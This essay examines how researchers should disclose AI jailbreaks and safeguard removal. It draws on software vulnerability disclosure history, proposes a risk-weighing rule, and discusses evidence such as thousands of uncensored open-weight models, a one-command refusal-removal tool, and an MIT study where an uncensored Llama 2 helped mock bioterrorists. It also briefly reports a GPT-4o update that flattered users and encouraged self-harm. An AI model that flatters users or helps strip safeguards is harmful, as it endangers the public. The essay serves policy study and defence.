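# Publishing research on jailbreaks and safeguard removal: when it helps, when it harms, and how to disclose it

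## How safeguards fail, and what software security does about disclosure

Developers of large AI models add safeguards before release to stop the models from helping with harmful tasks, such as breaking into a company's network or making a chemical weapon. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Filters are separate programs that check what users type and what the model answers. Account monitoring lets a company spot customers who misuse its service and cut them off. The makers of the most capable models often combine all of these, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but people still get around them.

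Anyone who finds a way past a model's safeguards has to decide whether to publish it, what to leave out, whom to tell first and how long to wait. Software security researchers have faced the same decisions for decades, and people who test AI models have borrowed much of their vocabulary. How well software security's disclosure rules fit AI models depends on what the researcher has found.

### Jailbreaks, safeguard removal and evaluation methods

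A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without changing the model. Some jailbreaks work only for a narrow class of requests, but a universal jailbreak works across many different harmful requests, so finding one can give access to most of what the safeguards protect. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), two researchers who test models for these weaknesses, report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple techniques that were already public.

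Jailbreaks matter most for hosted models, which run only on the servers of their developer or a partner, because users can do little except send them text. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model (the "weights", the numbers set by training). Its users can therefore turn to safeguard removal, which means changing the model so that it no longer refuses. People do this most often by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Casper and colleagues point to thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data undoes any model's safeguards, so protections against tampering can only make removal more laborious. Filters are even weaker for open-weight models, because whoever runs the model can switch them off.

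The two categories overlap a little. Some developers offer a service for fine-tuning their hosted models, and several of the demonstrations that Casper and colleagues cite used such services. In those cases the developer still holds the model and can screen the training data or close the service. Who controls the copy of the model therefore matters more for disclosure than which technique the researcher used.

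An evaluation method is a procedure for measuring what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Many evaluation methods use a jailbreak or safeguard removal as a tool, because testers learn little about a model's capabilities if it refuses every question about, say, dangerous pathogens. Removing the refusals shows them what a determined misuser could get out of it. Casper and colleagues consider tests of this kind necessary for judging the real-world risk of open-weight models. Publishing such a method differs from publishing a jailbreak because the method contains no fault for a company to repair, and its main readers are people who will test the next model. But a full description may also reveal the attack it uses, so researchers who never set out to find a jailbreak can still face the problem of how to disclose one.

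### Findings that a developer can repair, and findings that nobody can

Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a company can usually fix a jailbreak in a hosted model once it learns of it. It can also withdraw the model. OpenAI did something close to this in April 2025, when it returned GPT-4o to its previous version after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. That was a fault in the model's behaviour, not a jailbreak, but a company can respond to a jailbreak in the same way. A researcher who reports an attack privately and waits a few weeks can therefore hope that it no longer works on that model by the time the public reads about it.

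Developers have no such control over released weights. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o episode with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company, which had more than three million downloads a month when they wrote. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, existing copies would still work. Releasing a corrected version would not help much either. A faulty web browser endangers its owner, who therefore has good reason to install the patch, but the owner of a downloaded model may be the person the safeguards were meant to stop, and can keep using the old copy.

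A report about an open-weight model thus doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded, though it may improve the next release. The developer can filter dangerous material out of the training data, try training methods that make tampering harder, or open access in stages before releasing the weights. It is still partly unclear whether these measures work. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which data filtering sharply reduced a model's knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and another in which a filter applied to gpt-oss was ineffective.

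Delaying publication of a flaw in a hosted model gives the developer time to fix it. With released weights, a delay only keeps the finding from misusers for a while, and the copies in circulation stay as weak as before. The case for withholding the finding then has to rest on the danger of the information itself. Philosophers and biosecurity researchers use the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from spreading true information. The size of the hazard depends on the added risk, meaning the harm that publication makes possible beyond what misusers could already do. If a dangerous technique is already in common use, publishing it may add almost no risk.

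Software also varies in how easily it can be fixed. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* contrasts online services, which can often deliver a fix to most customers quickly, with internet-connected household and industrial devices, where a repair may require replacing the device and may never happen. Hosted models are similar to online services in this respect, while open-weight models are even harder to fix than those devices.

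### Secrecy, full disclosure and coordinated disclosure

In the early years of computer networks, a person who found a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could use, usually told only the vendor. In 1988 an internet worm reached 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then connected, by the count of the Video History Project (2011). The response included the founding of a Computer Emergency Response Team, now the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). The security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) recounts in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that people sent their discoveries to CERT/CC, which verified them, alerted the vendors and published the details once a fix was available.

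If nothing appeared in public until the vendor had a fix, the vendor had no reason to hurry, and by Schneier's account many flaws stayed open for years. Some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak. Others dismissed reports as "theoretical". In *Hacking Security*, Goerzen and Coleman say this dismissal provoked the hacker group L0pht and its slogan of making the theoretical practical.

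This frustration led to full disclosure, the practice of publishing everything about a flaw to everyone at once, typically with working attack code. Its best-known venue was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993. Supporters argued that full disclosure put pressure on vendors, let users protect themselves or choose another product, and let other researchers check the finding and whether the patch worked. They also argued that secrecy protected less than it seemed to. An article from the computing association USENIX (1999) argued that whatever one person finds, someone else has probably found already or soon will, which implies that the added risk of publishing is small.

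Many security specialists never fully accepted full disclosure. Gene Spafford (1994), a computer scientist at Purdue University, wrote on Bugtraq that he generally opposed releasing attack details immediately, especially without a fix, but favoured publishing them once the flaw was repaired. In 2001 Scott Culp, who ran Microsoft's security response centre, called the prevailing practice "information anarchy" and pointed to computer worms such as Code Red and Nimda, which exploited flaws after researchers had shown how those flaws worked.

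Schneier described the disagreement using a graph of the danger from a flaw over time. The danger rises when somebody discovers the flaw, as word spreads, and after the announcement, and it jumps by orders of magnitude when someone writes an automatic tool that unskilled people can use. It falls after the patch, but never to zero, because many users do not install patches. The area under the curve is the "window of exposure", and both camps wanted to make it small. Advocates of secrecy hoped to do this by keeping the danger low, and advocates of full disclosure by shortening the time it lasted.

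Schneier judged that full disclosure had helped much more than it hurt, but Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) drew on ten years of the company's experience to argue that exploitation becomes significantly more likely once details are public. Neither gave figures to support the claim. Good figures would be hard to get because, as CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out, the flaws that people successfully kept secret are hidden from view. Both claims could be true, because publication can increase attacks on one flaw while making vendors repair many later ones faster.

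Even Schneier set limits on disclosure. He wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice and thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use attack tools. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems, such as his example of air traffic control, if nobody could easily fix them and their abuse would do serious harm. Flaws in an open-weight model are certainly hard to fix, but whether their abuse would do serious harm depends on what the model can do.

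Software security settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise. The finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or an agreed time. Vendors had called an earlier version "responsible disclosure", under which the finder told only the vendor until a patch was out. Katie Moussouris introduced the new name in Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), and argued that "responsible" was too subjective and had mainly produced quarrels. The one change in substance was that the finder and vendor could publish details before the patch if attackers were already using the flaw, with the emphasis on helping people defend themselves.

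Schneier argued in 2007 that the compromise of giving vendors a head start is a good idea only as long as researchers can still resort to full disclosure, because a vendor who knows that the researcher will stay silent is back where vendors were in the early 1990s.

### CERT/CC's deadline and the use of an embargo

CERT/CC responded to vendors' inaction by setting a deadline for disclosure. From October 2000, under a policy announced on Bugtraq (CERT/CC, 2000), it would publish every reported vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It continued to withhold working attack code, *Government Technology* reported at the time. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets a 45-day deadline, with exceptions. The period is shorter if there is evidence of attacks, and longer if the repair requires changing a technical standard or the core of an operating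 system. CERT/CC regards 45 days as already tough for a large organisation, and doubts that a shorter deadline would get anything fixed sooner.

The waiting period is an embargo, an agreed time during which those who know of a reported flaw keep it from the public. It lets vendors prepare defences before attackers learn what to attack. CERT/CC's *Embargo Principles* require a definite end date, recommend a length of a few days to a few months, and rule out repeated extensions that amount to permanent silence. They also recommend telling as few people as the repair allows, because embargoes fail more often as they grow longer and include more people. Somebody else may also find the flaw independently during the embargo. CERT/CC accepts that an embargo is not always useful, and a flaw that nobody can repair is an obvious candidate for disclosure without one.

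An embargo in this sense is a voluntary arrangement that a participant may leave, whereas a non-disclosure agreement is a contract with penalties. Many bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws, blur this distinction by making payment conditional on silence. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises companies against blanket non-disclosure agreements. It also recommends safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who make a good-faith effort to follow the company's stated rules. People who test a hosted AI model can also lose access to it, so safe harbor for AI testing has to include a promise not to ban researchers who make that effort.

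### Where the comparison with software breaks down

A typical software vulnerability is a programming mistake that the same input triggers each time, so an engineer can fix the code and confirm that the attack no longer works. A language model's weakness is statistical, and the model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and give a harmful answer to the same prompt on the next. This is why Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, want reports about a model's outputs to include a measure of how often the bad output appears. It also makes it harder to say when a flaw is fixed. Suppose a jailbreak works in six attempts out of ten, and after an update in one out of fifty. The developer has made real progress, but an attacker who keeps trying will still get through. An embargo that lasts until the flaw is fixed therefore has no clear end unless the parties agree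 in advance what failure rate counts as fixed.

A weakness in one developer's model is also often present in similar models from other developers, and Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. Software products can share flaws too, since many share components, but the finder can usually name the component and the people who maintain it. CERT/CC had more difficulty with image classifiers and similar systems. Every classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard training procedure, proved vulnerable to inputs designed to fool it. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because the procedure's inventors had deployed nothing and no list existed of the products that used it. With large language models, the affected developers are at least easier to name. But publishing after one of them has a fix exposes the rest, while telling all of them increases the number of people who could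 leak the flaw. This has led to proposals for an AI clearing house modeled on CERT/CC. A transferable jailbreak matters less for open-weight models, because a user who can remove the safeguards outright has little need of it.

People in AI also disagree about what counts as a flaw. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Such programmes concentrate on conventional security problems like stolen data or access to other people's accounts. Google says it excludes jailbreaks because fixing one takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, citing methods that let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both can be right about different cases, since blocking a known class is easier than making a model robust to classes nobody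 has thought of yet.

The word "flaw" fits safeguard removal even less well. People value open-weight models largely because they can alter them, and removing refusals takes the same kind of training as adapting a model to legal or medical work. A researcher who reports that fine-tuning removes an open-weight model's refusals is usually telling the developer something it already knew at release.

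## Deciding whether to discuss a method at all

A private report about safeguard removal usually achieves little, so the researcher's main decision is whether to discuss the method publicly.

1. Fine-tuning is a standard technique, and its use for removing safeguards is common knowledge.
2. Discussing that use in public therefore adds little risk.
3. Future models will be able to do more harm than present ones, and nobody can recall their weights after release.
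4. Developers and governments therefore need ways to find out, before a release, what a model could do for someone who removes its safeguards.
5. General testing methods of this kind would prevent more harm than silence about a well-known technique would.

The conclusion is that researchers should discuss safeguard removal openly, at least as far as testing requires it.

The clearest early version comes from Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), most of them at MIT or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*. They had volunteers pose as bioterrorists and question Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and a copy without safeguards. They noted that an "uncensored" version of the smallest Llama 2 had appeared on a public site within two days of the model's release, and that producing one from the largest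 had cost about $200, compared with an estimated $3–6 million to train such a model from scratch. They granted that unrestricted release of existing models arguably did not yet do net harm, but expected that it would with future ones. Answering critics on an online forum, one of them described the paper as an attempt to warn the world about more capable models without increasing the likelihood that people would misuse the current ones, which it was too late to control.

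Gopal and colleagues used this reasoning to support a liability law for developers who release weights. The argument about testing methods comes from other sources. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) recommends that outside auditors use fine-tuning to search for harmful abilities that training has suppressed but not erased. A forum contributor who worked on biosafety tests said more bluntly that tests miss much of what a model could do for someone misusing it if the testers can't fine-tune it.

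### Weighing the benefit against the added risk

The argument compares a benefit with a risk, so it helps to write the comparison down. Publish if

B > (p₁ − p₀) × H

where B is the benefit of publishing, p₀ is the chance that a misuser has the method if the researcher stays silent, p₁ is the chance if the researcher publishes, and H is the harm to expect from a misuser who has it. The right-hand side is the added risk. B and H have to be in the same unit, such as lives or dollars, and B includes only what publication achieves beyond a private report to the developer.

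The table applies the rule to two cases. All its numbers are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

| | Widely known technique | New universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| p₀ | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| p₁ | 0.96 | 0.65 |
| H | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Added risk | 10 | 600 |
| B | 50 | 200 |
| Decision | Publish | Do not publish yet |

H is the same in both cases, and publishing the jailbreak would bring four times the benefit. The answers still differ because publication barely changes the misuser's chances in one case but changes them greatly in the other.

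The second answer can change with time. Suppose the researcher tells the developer, who blocks the jailbreak well enough to lower H to 100. B also falls, say to 100, because the private report has already delivered some of the benefit. Publication now adds a risk of 60, which is less than B, so the researcher should publish. This is the usual argument for coordinated disclosure.

It can also change with a better estimate of p₀, which depends on whether a misuser has any method that works as well as the new jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's report of tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models suggests that substitutes are sometimes easy to find. If that raises p₀ from 0.05 to 0.50, the added risk of publishing the new jailbreak falls to 150, and immediate publication passes the test.

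Nobody can measure these probabilities precisely, so it is often easier to work out how large p₁ − p₀ would have to be to reverse the decision. That threshold is B divided by H. For the widely known technique it is five percentage points, and a researcher can be fairly confident that one more article on fine-tuning raises a misuser's chances by less than that.

The rule also treats misusers as if they were all alike. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, point out that publication helps most those in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. The added risk is then a sum over groups, in which n is the number of people in group i:

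Σ nᵢ × (p₁ᵢ − p₀ᵢ) × Hᵢ

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a paper raises the chance of having a usable method from 0.95 to 0.96 for each of 10 experts, from 0.30 to 0.70 for each of 100 competent programmers, and from 0.001 to 0.002 for each of 10,000 novices. On average, 0.1 more experts, 40 more programmers and 10 more novices would then have the method. If the researcher also releases an easy tool that raises each novice's chance to 0.05, the average increase among novices becomes 490 instead of 10.

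The premise that a method is already common knowledge applies better to discussing fine-tuning than to releasing software. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) bundles two ways of removing safeguards with test questions, so that evaluators can measure how dangerous an open-weight model becomes once its safeguards are gone. That convenience also helps novices. But novices can also download a model that someone else has altered, and Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the number of models with deliberately removed safeguards at 7,000. The toolkit adds very little when an altered copy of a model is already available. It could matter more in the first days after a new release, before anyone has shared one.

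### Knowing that something is possible

Someone can know that fine-tuning removes refusals without having a working recipe. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes a data hazard, where the danger lies in specific data such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough to create risk because a well-prepared reader can work out the details. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough. Bostrom's example is the nuclear bomb, since other countries learned from its existence that the effort to build one could succeed.

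For people who already fine-tune models, the step from idea to recipe seems to have been short even in 2023. That October, Simon Lermen and Jeffrey Ladish reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B* that they had removed nearly all of a large open model's refusals. In the forum discussion that followed, at least two readers said they had found the same thing in their own projects, and Lermen and Ladish had learned of another team that did similar work in parallel. Such independent discovery is good evidence for a high p₀ among skilled people, but much weaker evidence about people who have never trained a model.

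AI agents are now narrowing that difference. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* calls the engineering skill needed for fine-tuning a fragile barrier, since AI companies are trying to build systems that do such engineering on their own. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* raises a similar concern about open-weight biology models, which have historically taken time and skill to alter. If an agent can turn a general idea into a working method, then p₀ is high for nearly everyone who has heard of fine-tuning, and discussing it again adds even less. But agents make discussing a new method riskier. A reader with a good agent may need only the idea, so leaving out the details protects less than it used to, and the researcher has to think harder about whether to mention the method at all.

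Bostrom's third category, the attention hazard, is the most direct challenge to the argument. It arises when someone draws attention to a potent idea that is already public. An adversary has to search countless ways of doing harm for the ones most likely to work, and experts shorten that search when they discuss which dangers worry them most. Bostrom concludes that discussing an idea can do further harm even if the idea is already public. Gopal and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which information is hazardous only if it could cause significant harm and "is not readily available elsewhere". Their definition excludes attention hazards by assumption.

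The rule can accommodate Bostrom's point if p₀ is the chance that a misuser both knows the method and thinks of using it. For safeguard removal that correction is probably small, because looking for a version that doesn't refuse is an obvious next step for someone an open model has just refused. The attention hazard is larger when a paper identifies which model is most useful for which kind of weapon. In a study like Gopal and colleagues', the choice of subject therefore creates more of this hazard than the remarks about fine-tuning do. They took some precautions, choosing a historical virus that they judged unlikely to cause a pandemic today and leaving out the detailed chat logs.

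Secrecy can also attract attention. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices someone trying to hide an idea may infer that it is valuable. He mentions *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after the British government tried to ban it. If researchers suddenly stopped mentioning fine-tuning, they would run the same risk. Bostrom's paper lists ways true information can do harm and deliberately does not weigh them against the benefits, so it gives reasons to raise the estimate of added risk but does not settle whether to publish.

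### More capable models raise both sides

*Illusory Safety* (2025) found that models from several companies complied with most harmful requests after fine-tuning, and concluded that a fine-tunable model can be as capable at harmful tasks as at good ones. H therefore grows with each generation of models. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) judged that safeguard failures had so far had relatively limited effects, and urged preparation for worse. That was reasonable in 2024, but the future they wanted to prepare for has partly arrived. Casper describes the release of open-weight models with frontier capabilities as a weekly event.

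A rising H is a problem for the argument, because a technique that works on today's models will probably work on later ones. If H rises from 1,000 to 10,000 for the widely known technique in the table, one percentage point of extra access adds a risk of 100. That is twice the benefit, so under the rule, the technique should not be discussed. Common knowledge makes the added risk negligible only if p₁ − p₀ is very close to zero, and the difference has to be even smaller as models become more dangerous.

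The benefit may rise too, however. Suppose publication helps mainly by preventing the same harm, for instance because a test leads a developer to keep a dangerous model's weights private. If q is the chance that publication prevents the harm, then B is roughly q × H, and the rule becomes

q × H > (p₁ − p₀) × H, or simply q > p₁ − p₀

H drops out of the comparison, so the decision depends on whether publication is more likely to prevent the harm than to enable it. If q is 0.02 and p₁ − p₀ is 0.01, the researcher should publish whether H is 1,000 or 10,000.

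In this version, much depends on whether somebody can act on the results. For a model that millions of people have already downloaded, q is close to zero because nobody can recall the copies. It could be substantial for an unreleased model, since its developer can still change the training data or withhold the weights. The argument is therefore strongest for testing methods that developers will apply to later models, and weaker for another demonstration on a model that has already been released.

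A critic of Gopal and colleagues' study asked on a forum why, if the worry is about future models, it tested a current one in a small experiment without a control group. The experiment does show that safeguards trained into an open model will not withstand fine-tuning, and the same should be true of more capable models unless somebody develops safeguards that resist it. But testing Llama 2 provides little evidence about how much a more capable model would help a terrorist.

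### Small publications that add up

Many publications helped make fine-tuning cheap and familiar, and most of them had nothing to do with misuse. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) survey this research in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, including work that cut the memory required for fine-tuning fifteen-fold. They reason that potential attackers differ in how worthwhile an attack would be for them, so each fall in cost makes an attack worthwhile for a few more. Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper fine-tuning helps attackers more than the states trying to stop them, because a state's main difficulty is identifying and catching attackers. They think the argument applies more to the next generation of models than to those of 2023, and they are unsure how easily attackers could obtain the data to teach a model new dangerous skills.

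Removing safeguards has become faster and cheaper. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports that the computing time fell from hundreds of hours in 2022 to tens of hours in 2023 and minutes in 2024, when standard methods removed the safety training of a large Llama 3 model for less than $2.50. Researchers who published in 2023 or 2024 could truthfully say that the technique was already cheap and well known, but this was partly because earlier papers had helped to make it so.

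Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard the existing literature and the likelihood that another research group will publish a method, though their framework does count a misuser's own ability to discover it. They argue that researchers should instead ask what decision they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That is sensible for papers that others might publish later, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. It is harder to defend for papers already in print, because no policy can withdraw them. The choice matters less for safeguard removal, because hobbyists were sharing altered versions of Llama 2 within days and would have done so without any paper.

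Their question does expose an accounting error, though, which is to count earlier papers when estimating p₀ but forget them when estimating B. Suppose ten papers each raise p by five percentage points, taking it from 0.45 to 0.95, with H at 1,000. Each adds a risk of 50. Each author counts everyone the paper might alert, estimates B at 60 and publishes. But the ten papers alert mostly the same people, so their joint benefit might be only 150, while their joint added risk is 500. (These numbers are invented too.) Someone who defends a paper by saying that everybody already knows the technique therefore also has to explain what readers will learn from it.

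Delaying access to a dangerous capability can be worthwhile even if the related defence is right that everyone will get it eventually, whatever researchers do. Chan and colleagues calculate that if GPT-4 cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would be $100 million × 0.5^(t/9) after t months, reaching $1,000 after about 149 months, or a little over 12 years. Society could use those years to develop broad-spectrum antiviral drugs or better liability rules. But the delay lasts that long only if misusers have to train the model themselves. It ends as soon as a company releases the weights of an equally capable model.

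### Whether publication favours defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper after a dispute over GPT-2, an early text generator. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full model because it feared misuse, and called its gradual release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Researchers who published similar models replied with arguments from computer security. They said that malicious people would build their own models anyway, that defenders needed to study the attack, and that "security through obscurity" did not work.

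Shevlane and Dafoe think those arguments suit software because a patch often takes only weeks to write, removes the flaw completely and reaches users automatically. Flaws in other fields can be harder to fix. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He said there was no fully effective remedy short of giving up master-key systems, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Nuclear engineering differs even more from software, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. For AI, Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. Much of their reasoning concerns AI that imitates people. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone, which is hard to defend against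 because no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice.

Safeguard removal resembles the master key in that nobody can repair the copies of a model already in circulation. It differs from the centrifuge because defenders can use the same knowledge directly. A developer that removes its own model's safeguards before release learns what misusers will be able to do with it. Few parties control the remedy at that stage, which Shevlane and Dafoe count in favour of publication. Both advantages largely disappear after release.

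They add that a warning is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology, because defenders will have thought of it too. That applies to the bare statement that fine-tuning removes refusals, which should no longer surprise developers of open-weight models. To be useful, further publication has to give defenders something they lack, such as a reliable way to measure what a particular model can do once its refusals are gone.

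Researchers still use the computer security arguments. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) defends publication partly by arguing that withholding the findings would be security through obscurity, which does not stop adversaries from discovering failures themselves. Yet its ethics statement says the method helps adversaries in the short term, and to that extent p₁ is higher than p₀. The case for publishing then depends on the long-term gain to defenders, and it is weaker because, as the statement acknowledges, the method calls for new kinds of safeguards that are still a research problem. The researchers did tell the models' developers before publishing, and they left out dangerous details.

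### Publishing a problem without a solution

In the forum discussion of Lermen and Ladish's Llama 2 study, one reader wrote that it was inappropriate to highlight a safety concern without offering a solution. He had confirmed the weakness in his own work but chose not to post about it because he had no remedy. He voted against the study and a companion post because they described the mechanics at length. Another participant's team planned to take its results privately to politicians and ask for legislation.

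The study's author answered that he had asked quite a few people whether publishing would add danger. He did not know whether anyone could build safety training that withstands fine-tuning, but he thought that either way, someone first had to state and show that existing safety training does not.

The objection is strongest when a fix is likely to come soon and a few people can produce it in private. Coordinated disclosure works under those conditions, and a researcher who has found a jailbreak in a hosted model should usually accept the objection. The conditions did not hold for Llama 2, because nobody knew how to make an open model's refusals permanent. Waiting for a fix could have meant waiting indefinitely, and researchers who did not know of the weakness would have had no reason to look for one. The objector had also found the weakness without help, which suggests that his silence kept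 it from few people with the skill to use it.

Warning politicians privately avoids some of the added risk. But a legislator who hears that a large company's safety measures are worthless will want evidence that independent experts can check, and the company will want to dispute it. That argument is hard to keep entirely confidential.

The objector seems to have had a technical remedy in mind. Lermen and Ladish did propose a different remedy, that developers who cannot limit what a model will do should limit who gets its weights. Meta could have adopted that policy for its next model without any advance in research. Whether or not the policy was right, Lermen and Ladish could hardly have argued for it in public without saying that fine-tuning defeats the safeguards.

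## Estimating what publication adds for misusers

There is evidence about each term on the harm side of the decision rule. Counts of altered models on public repositories help estimate p₀, the chance that a misuser already has a way around the safeguards. Trials in which novices work with an AI model help estimate H, the harm a misuser could then do. Records of real misuse could help estimate p₁ by showing whether misusers learn from published research, but so far they seldom show this.

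### Altered models that are already public

An uncensored version of the smallest Llama 2 appeared within two days, but a good uncensored version of a large model could take longer. *Badllama 3* reports that it took 20 days for anyone to release a high-quality uncensored version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 2024. Between 2023 and 2024, the price of removing a large model's safeguards fell by a factor of about 80.

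People now alter models in bulk. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original altered models that appeared on Hugging Face, the main public repository, between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 repackaged copies, mostly compressed to run on ordinary computers. According to 10a Labs, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, gathered 17,104 candidates from the same site and identified about 11,000 as uncensored.

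Such totals depend heavily on what the researchers count. Including repackaged copies overstates how many different models a misuser can choose from, so the count of 3,471 originals is more useful for estimating p₀. That figure is still rough, because it covers repository pages, some of which may hold the same model, and an AI classifier sorted the pages without a human check.

The copies do make altered models hard to withdraw. One account that had repackaged 936 altered models has disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs found that copies persist elsewhere and concluded that removing the originals does little to reduce supply. Once an altered version of a model has spread, its p₀ is unlikely to fall.

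The delays of two and 20 days are probably shorter now, at least for small models, because a free tool released in late 2025 removes refusals with a single command. 10a Labs dated every upload but did not report how soon after a model's release the first altered version appeared, so its report does not provide newer figures.

A researcher can also check whether other people have already published versions of the model under study with its safeguards removed. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), whose title uses hobbyists' name for one kind of safeguard removal, reports such a check for ten models and found altered versions of nine. The researchers put their own versions of the tenth behind a form that might deter a few people but automatically approves every request. They released most of the rest openly and withheld their versions of one model because of the developer's licence terms.

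The paper's ethics statement claims that comparable models are already available, but not that they work equally well. The study had not tested how often the existing altered versions of four of the nine models still refused, so some of those versions may be poor substitutes.

The size of the altered models also matters. About 41% of the entries in 10a Labs' survey have between three and eight billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The largest open-weight models contain far more knowledge but need expensive hardware to run. Thousands of altered small models are therefore weak evidence that a misuser has a usable copy of a very capable one.

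### What one published tool changed

The release of the one-command tool is close to a natural experiment. 10a Labs found no models made with it in October 2025 and 132 in November, more than half of that month's originals. People published about 89 altered models a month in the 22 months before the release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. That later period accounts for more than two-fifths of all the originals in the survey. The number of people or groups producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

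Schneier expected this kind of jump when someone automates an attack, though the tool did not cause all of it. In early 2026 the tool accounted for 54% of new originals. If that share held for the average of 338 a month, about 155 were made in other ways, still well above the earlier 89, so interest in altered models was evidently growing anyway.

It is also unclear how much the extra supply increased use. 10a Labs searched the code-sharing site GitHub for applications that use uncensored models, and found that the number of new ones rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. But the acceleration began in mid-2025, months before the tool came out, and coincided with improvements to Ollama, a popular program for downloading and running models. Someone who only wants a working uncensored model gains little from having 3,500 to choose from instead of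 2,000, and gains more from easier installation.

The tool uses a kind of safeguard removal for which 10a Labs cites a 2024 paper by Andy Arditi and colleagues. The paper contributed a cheaper way to remove refusals, which people had been doing by fine-tuning since at least 2023. More than a year later, somebody else packaged the method as software for people with no training in the subject. An estimate of p₁ that considers only who can follow the paper would have missed most of this effect, because the new producers needed only the software.

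The argument that discussing fine-tuning does little harm may still hold, but the episode shows that it doesn't apply to every way of removing safeguards. A new technique can add risk even when an older one achieves the same result, if the new one is easier to automate.

### The MIT hackathon

Counts of altered models don't measure how much harm those models make possible. Gopal and colleagues made an early attempt to measure this in a 2023 study in which volunteers posed as bioterrorists. They recruited 17 people around Boston through professional networks, ranging from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. None were virology researchers. The volunteers had to work out how to obtain the 1918 influenza virus while being open about their purpose. They questioned the intact Llama 2 and the uncensored copy side by side, and could search the web for papers the models suggested.

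Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction to reveal their malicious purpose in every question. The intact model almost always refused them, while the uncensored one almost always tried to help, sometimes after a remark about ethics. All but one participant found the uncensored model much more helpful.

No participant obtained enough information to acquire the virus in the one to three hours they had, though one came very close. Several learned that the project would be feasible for someone with suitable laboratory skills. Some also obtained advice on spreading a pathogen, building laboratory equipment and avoiding DNA suppliers' checks. The model's errors and invented references wasted much of the participants' time.

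Gopal and colleagues then tested the uncensored model themselves and found that it could supply any key information participants had missed, if asked the right question. They estimated that it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes. That is a large condition, since few novices could spot errors in virology advice.

The study had no internet-only control group, so it could measure how much difference the refusals made, but not how much the uncensored model helped beyond what a search engine offers. Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that participants could have found the same information online, and replied that they did not claim otherwise. They said people use language models because the models save them from searching through many pages and make complex topics easier to understand. They argued that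 ease and apparent feasibility affect what people do.

That is plausible, but a control group could have tested it. If the model's value lies in speed, people with only a search engine should have made less progress in the same three hours. Without that comparison, the hackathon gives no usable figure for H.

Its information hazard policy has held up better. Gopal and colleagues had privately outlined several routes to the virus and listed the information each step required, so they could score the participants' chat logs. The paper includes a diagram of how many participants found each item, with the items redacted. It quotes only short, carefully selected model responses. Readers with a legitimate interest can ask the corresponding author for more logs, and the team decides each request individually.

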